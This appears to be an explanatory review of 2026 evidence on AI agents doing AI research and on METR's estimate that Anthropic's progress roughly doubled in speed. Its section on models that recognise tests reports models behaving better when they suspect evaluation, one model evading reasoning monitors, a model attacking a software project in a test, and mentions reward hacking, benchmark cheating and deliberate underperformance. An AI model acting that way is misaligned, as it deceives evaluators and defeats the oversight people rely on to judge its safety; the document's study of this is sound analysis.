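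### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question, and one of the paper's authors reviewed the result as if for the conference, without a rubric tied to one solution. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the reviewer has spent months on the same problem.

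One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs, and full internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

Both papers clearly failed: on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing almost impossible to understand, even after the researchers asked the agents for a more readable version.

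The agents did the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the harness that the researchers had to fix. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced reproducible results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, and each reviewer found something interesting in the results.

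Most of the problems came from what the agents did next. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from the first and settled on it after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on results from small or artificial datasets. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later complained about, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent, and their papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

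Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in contrast to the results on RE-Bench. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Perhaps the models are more honest about writing than about code, but the lack of a score they could raise in small steps may be enough to explain the difference.

#### What two cases can support

If an agent fails at both of two tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The number of failures alone is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but the result is more informative because neither paper came close and the two runs failed in similar ways. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, had nearly all the same faults, so they don't seem specific to one model or harness.

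The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. They are also coauthors of the study, and one member of its core team co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. Such bias could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but it is less likely to explain a score of 1 out of 6 with specific complaints that the AI reviewers shared. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, so others can check the criticisms against the agent's paper in the case where the original paper is now public.

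A human baseline would help more than a blind reviewer. The original authors had months, while the agents had six days, and a good researcher new to the question might also have written a poor paper in that time. The agents' unused budgets suggest that lack of time didn't hold them back, but the study can't show how far behind people they were. Kirgis and colleagues could give researchers who haven't seen the answer the same question and six days to work on it, then have the original authors review all the papers without knowing which ones the agents wrote.

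Blind review can also be inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. One earlier system submitted three papers to a workshop, and one met the standard for acceptance.

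### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, reported new time horizons and also tested models' judgement on smaller pieces of work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. Designing evaluations is a real part of AI research, and the designer must foresee most of the faults described in earlier sections, such as loopholes and unfair tests.

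According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff did not consider a single design useful. The summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can narrowly pass the bar and still be too weak for anyone to want it. In that case, the models have improved a good deal in a year but have not yet produced a design that saved METR's researchers any work.

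Newsroom America doesn't report how many people rated each design or how often they agreed, so it is hard to know how much to rely on a "borderline" rating. If one researcher would put a design just above the threshold and a colleague would put it just below, the difference between two models' ratings may come from who rated them. A "clearly below" rating is more reliable, because raters could disagree a good deal and still place the design below the threshold.

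In METR's other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result also depends on whose scores count as correct, since philosophers disagree about which arguments are good.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) dealt with such disagreement more openly in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. That left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred one. Human researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

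Guessing would score 50%, so the model's improvement over guessing was a little over a third of that of an experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, the model's score has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval of 50 to 70%. The model was therefore probably worse than the researchers, and it may have been no better than guessing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair objection to treating the 77% as a measure of the best human judgement, though more time might have helped either the researchers or the model.

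### Does unclear feedback explain the gap?

Many researchers attribute results like these to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A program can supply one in seconds for a mathematics problem or a piece of code, but not for a research direction that takes a year to produce results. If this explanation is right, models should improve fastest where answers are easy to check.

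That is roughly what has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above its predecessor "on verifiable tasks" but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The two models named in the title were at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

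All of this is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because work that is hard to check also tends to be longer, vaguer and more dependent on things nobody has written down. The figures OpenAI published in November illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents' work inside the company and where it remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

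If ease of checking were all that mattered, we would expect roughly the opposite result, because engineers can measure whether inference code is correct and fast, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. The coding tasks may have been harder, or have required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems. So a model can perform poorly even where feedback is clear, and the type of feedback is at most one of several causes.

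*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence because it varies the amount of feedback while keeping the task the same. An agent writes instructions for producing texts that should score highly with a judge, another model with a hidden rubric. The agent can learn what the judge rewards only by submitting samples for scoring, up to a fixed limit. Agents generally did better when the limit was higher. Fable 5 led when the limit was low but gained nothing from the highest limit, where it did about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. The results show that feedback matters, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would cope better with little feedback.

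#### Noise, elicitation and taste

Some of the gap might come from the tests. Graders of open-ended work are noisy, but random noise can't easily produce a gap between people and models when the same graders judge both. Suppose 20% of the labels in a test like TASTE were wrong at random. A perfect judge would score 80% instead of 100%, while a guesser would still score 50%. Because this noise makes good and bad judges look more alike, the true difference between the researchers and Fable 5 would be larger than 17 points. Noise is a bigger problem for METR's evaluation designs, which are judged against a bar instead of compared with each other.

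Poor elicitation is harder to dismiss. On AutoLab, a harness with instructions to keep improving the work tripled one model's score, and the agents in the shadow evaluations also stopped too soon. Girit and colleagues saw agents leave resources unused too. Kirgis and colleagues tried to correct this by setting a 48-hour minimum for exploration, which a second agent could waive, and giving both agents an extra day. The personas agent used nine hours of that day for one last experiment, which failed, and neither agent rethought its approach. Better instructions might have kept the papers within the page limit, but they seem less likely to have helped the agents judge which early failures to take seriously. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

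The third possibility is that models' taste differs from researchers' but is no worse. TASTE measures agreement with a group of safety researchers, who may share preferences and blind spots. A model that disagreed with them could be right, but finding out would require carrying out both proposals in each pair. The shadow evaluations are less open to this objection, because drawing a conclusion from a few failed attempts is a mistake regardless of taste. If an agent's taste differs from its employer's, the employer will have to check its choices even if the agent is right.

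The weakness in open-ended work is probably real. Different teams found it with different graders, and neither noise nor taste explains the failed papers well. Slow or unclear feedback is a plausible cause, but there is much less evidence for that.

### What research benchmarks score and what they leave out

In the shadow evaluations, the agents did best at the kind of work that benchmarks already measure. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts representative benchmarks into five levels by the claims they can support. The first level is that the output looks plausible. The second is correct results on a defined task, the third is a sound process, the fourth is performance compared with people or with what users need, and the fifth is a contribution to science. Most of the benchmarks are at the second level, and the paper leaves the fifth to future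 work.

It can be hard to establish whether a result is correct. On ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks, one Claude agent wrote programs that ran in 92.2% of cases but solved only 32.4% of the tasks. On DiscoveryBench, which scores hypotheses about a dataset, a model that never saw the data got 11.5 points and one that analysed it got 12.1. Like the do-nothing agent's result on τ-bench, this comparison shows how many points an agent can get without the skill being tested.

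Few research systems are released with enough material for anyone to verify their claims. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or the records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Developers also reported checking whether the findings were new for only 38% of the systems. This figure is less reliable than the others because a second person who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty. With the code alone, a reader can rerun an experiment but can't tell whether the developers ran it many times and reported only the best result.

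These evaluations almost never test the choice of a research question. PaperBench supplies the question, the method and the expected results. *ResearchClawBench* supplies the question and the data, and in the shadow evaluations the original authors wrote the question for the agent. When OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", it reported that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

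A few benchmarks come closer by having models assess ideas before anyone tests them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals for SoundnessBench, which tests whether a model can spot a flawed method in advance. Most of the labels come from reviewers' comments, but experts who saw only the proposals also judged 327 of them. The experts' judgments matter because a reviewer who has read the results may find a flaw that nobody could have seen beforehand. *TastyBench* has models compare summaries of papers and predict which will gather citations faster, and leading models did badly. The paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. A paper can gather them quickly because its topic is fashionable, and a model that learned to predict this would be good at following other researchers.

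## METR's assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic

Benchmarks give only indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up an AI company's work. In autumn 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing its staff to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

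### Why faster research counts as a risk

A model's skill at AI research is a concern because it could leave people less time to prepare for other dangers from AI, not because the skill is harmful in itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains that faster AI research could make all the other dangers the policy covers develop very quickly, including AI help with biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

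If a developer expects that in two years its models will be able to help build a biological weapon, and it needs 18 months to build and test safeguards, it has six months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the models will have that ability after one year and the safeguards will be six months late. AI could speed up the work on safeguards too, but some of it, such as passing a law or agreeing on rules with competitors, depends on people outside the company.

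Outside oversight has the same problem. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and those models can help build the next ones. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public may still be looking at the previous generation while this happens.

### Two companies' thresholds

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in either of two ways. One is that its models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

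- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

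Doubling the pace of progress means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which a company moving at double speed would need to achieve in one.

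At this threshold, the policy recommends that any developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe acting on their own and that even the best-resourced attackers couldn't steal and misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. Its plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour.

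The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. Evidence for this could be an AI research scientist better than any human, or development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration while progressing at well under half the speed specified in OpenAI's "Critical" test.

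### From benchmark scores to staff surveys

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of a risk category then called Model Autonomy, but warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI still listed safety decisions among the uses of coding scores, and added that faulty tests could misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

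A low score can support such a case. When GPT-4o solved a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, most of which should take a developer less than an hour, it was safe to conclude that the model could not replace a research engineer. A model that solves 97% might be able to replace one, or it might just be very good at fixing bugs. The high score removes a reason for thinking that the model isn't dangerous, though it doesn't show that it is. To keep getting evidence from low scores, developers need new tests that a model below the threshold would still fail.

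The LessWrong user wunan quoted a complaint that one of Anthropic's system cards described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation. The same card reported that the heaviest AI users estimated a median twofold gain in their own productivity, a figure wunan did not believe.

METR (2026) had similar doubts when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was low, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. The company's staff survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and METR's 2025 developer trial had shown how badly people can misjudge their own gains. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument relied substantially on internal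 tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

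### What METR examined

METR's investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work and held about 15 interviews. METR had three main kinds of evidence: what staff told it, internal data on matters such as computing power, headcount and AI use, and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models.

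METR had far better access than an evaluator usually gets. It could place each model, including those Anthropic never released, on a timeline by the day most employees got access to it. However, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

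### An estimate of about two

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can compare an old model that fails the hard ones with a new model that passes all the easy ones.

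| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |

METR gives two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. One is that Anthropic's earlier results were understated. If the index now rises by 19 points a year and seemed to rise by 10 before, progress looks 1.9 times as fast, but it is only 1.4 times as fast if the earlier rise was really 13.5 points. The other is that competitors fit their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

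Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same. A single jump might come from one good idea, while a lasting change of pace suggests that the research process has changed. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less likely, but a year of results from one company is still not much data.

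METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that figure, if progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life".

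Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models seem to improve faster on those tasks, so research that depends on judgement may not have sped up as much. METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high, such as an unusually slow period before October 2025, and reasons it could be too low, such as automation being closer than it seems. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which can hide further progress.

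### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate because the main danger here is the speed of AI development, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. METR kept the right to state where it had relied on withheld evidence, and it lists the kinds: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

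Outsiders can compare the AECI result with the public record of released models, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, or how firmly the withheld evidence supports a factor of two. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant. A second team with the same access might therefore reach a different estimate.

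METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The gap matters because AI that speeds up research leaves more time to develop safeguards if the company also uses it heavily on safety work than if it does not.

Companies have begun to publish their pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's history of pretraining loss. He proposed that each company commit to staying within certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model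 capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has no pass mark that every model eventually reaches, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models gain much of their ability to code and solve scientific problems. A company that greatly improved its reinforcement learning could make rapid progress without any change in its loss curve.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

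Anthropic said in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the withheld evidence.

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above two. But Anthropic's wording only requires that the company expect a doubling and that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it. The choice of baseline could raise or lower the estimate. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, which would give a smaller increase. On the other hand, AI was already helping with research in 2025, so progress without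 it might have been slower than METR's baseline. Cotra's reading seems reasonable, though Anthropic could also use the public figures to argue that it is slightly below the threshold.

Cotra also argues that doubling the speed of progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. In the example from Anthropic's policy, double speed means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Algorithms normally contribute a threefold gain each year, so the company needs three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) in one.

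Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. It rises to perhaps ten because people try the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

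The calculation shows why doubling researchers' productivity does not double progress, but the figure of ten depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would take 4.8 times the labour, and with 0.3 it would take 39 times. The staff reports are weak support because people have misjudged such gains before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. However, that judgement was about an earlier model and came before METR's assessment.

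### Shares of work and speed-ups

Anthropic also publishes its own measures. Infobae reported that, according to the company's October securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

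These percentages measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work gets done. If an engineer would have taken an hour to write a program but instead spends 50 minutes instructing Claude and checking its code, Claude has written 100% of the program but saved only ten minutes.

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, relates the two. If a share f of the old working time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

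1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster.

If half of the work becomes ten times as fast, f is 0.5 and s is 10. The work as a whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the work as a whole would be only twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

With f = 0.26 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1.3. But f is a share of the time the work used to take, and the 26% might instead be a share of the time it takes now. In that case, 100 hours of today's work would include 26 hours that once took 260 and 74 that have not changed. The same work would once have taken 334 hours, which is a speed-up of 3.3 with the same s. The 26% may also include projects that nobody would have started without AI, and those save no time.

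Cotra's tenfold gain in labour also looks demanding under this formula. If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times faster to reach tenfold. That is possible only if AI helps a lot with work that people lead, including reading, discussion and decisions.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain this implies. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models Kwa tried show researchers becoming more than twice as productive. For example, if value is the square root of the product of code and other work, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work yields √8, or about 2.8, times the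 value. But AI tends to write longer code than people do, so the assumption may well be wrong, and Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers also need to know how a model behaves, because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to sabotage that research. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes its usual behavior hard to measure. A model might notice that a company in a scenario has an invented name, or that an opportunity to cheat is too convenient, and behave better than it would in real work.

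Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 8% of all the tests. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80%, they will see misbehaviour in 2%, so the successor will look four times safer even though it is no safer.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its results on most alignment tests were about the same as before, which is less reassuring if it recognised more of the tests. In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less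 often but said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the newer models may have been better at recognising the test.

A model may recognise a test without saying so, and evaluators can count only the cases in which it mentions its suspicion. More realistic tests help, as do comparisons with records of the model's ordinary work. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI may come to do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that the evidence would then need careful checks for manipulation. Anthropic's models have already done a small part of this analysis by rating how much of the company's research Claude leads.

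METR's estimate depends less on how models behave in tests, because it concerns progress that the company has made, but test behaviour can still affect it. Progress would look slower if a model recognised a benchmark and deliberately did badly, and faster if a model cheated in the way that distorted GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements. A hospital can buy a better model in a day, but may need years to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. AI companies have delays too, because experiments wait for computing power, people review the results, and managers decide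 what to try next. The bottleneck formula supports this argument, because the faster AI does its part, the more the total time depends on everything else.

The reply is that METR measured the company's overall progress. If AI had only produced more code for people to review, Anthropic's models would not have improved any faster. The estimated doubling already includes delays from meetings, approvals and queues for computing power. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This part of the reply is weaker, because Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, and a bottleneck may become visible only when a company reaches it.

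The two views are partly about different things. An AI company can reorganise its research around agents much faster than a hospital or a government can change its work, so AI could advance twice as fast while its effects elsewhere arrive slowly. But if regulators, courts and outside evaluators also adapt as slowly as the sceptics expect, they will fall even further behind if AI companies double their speed.
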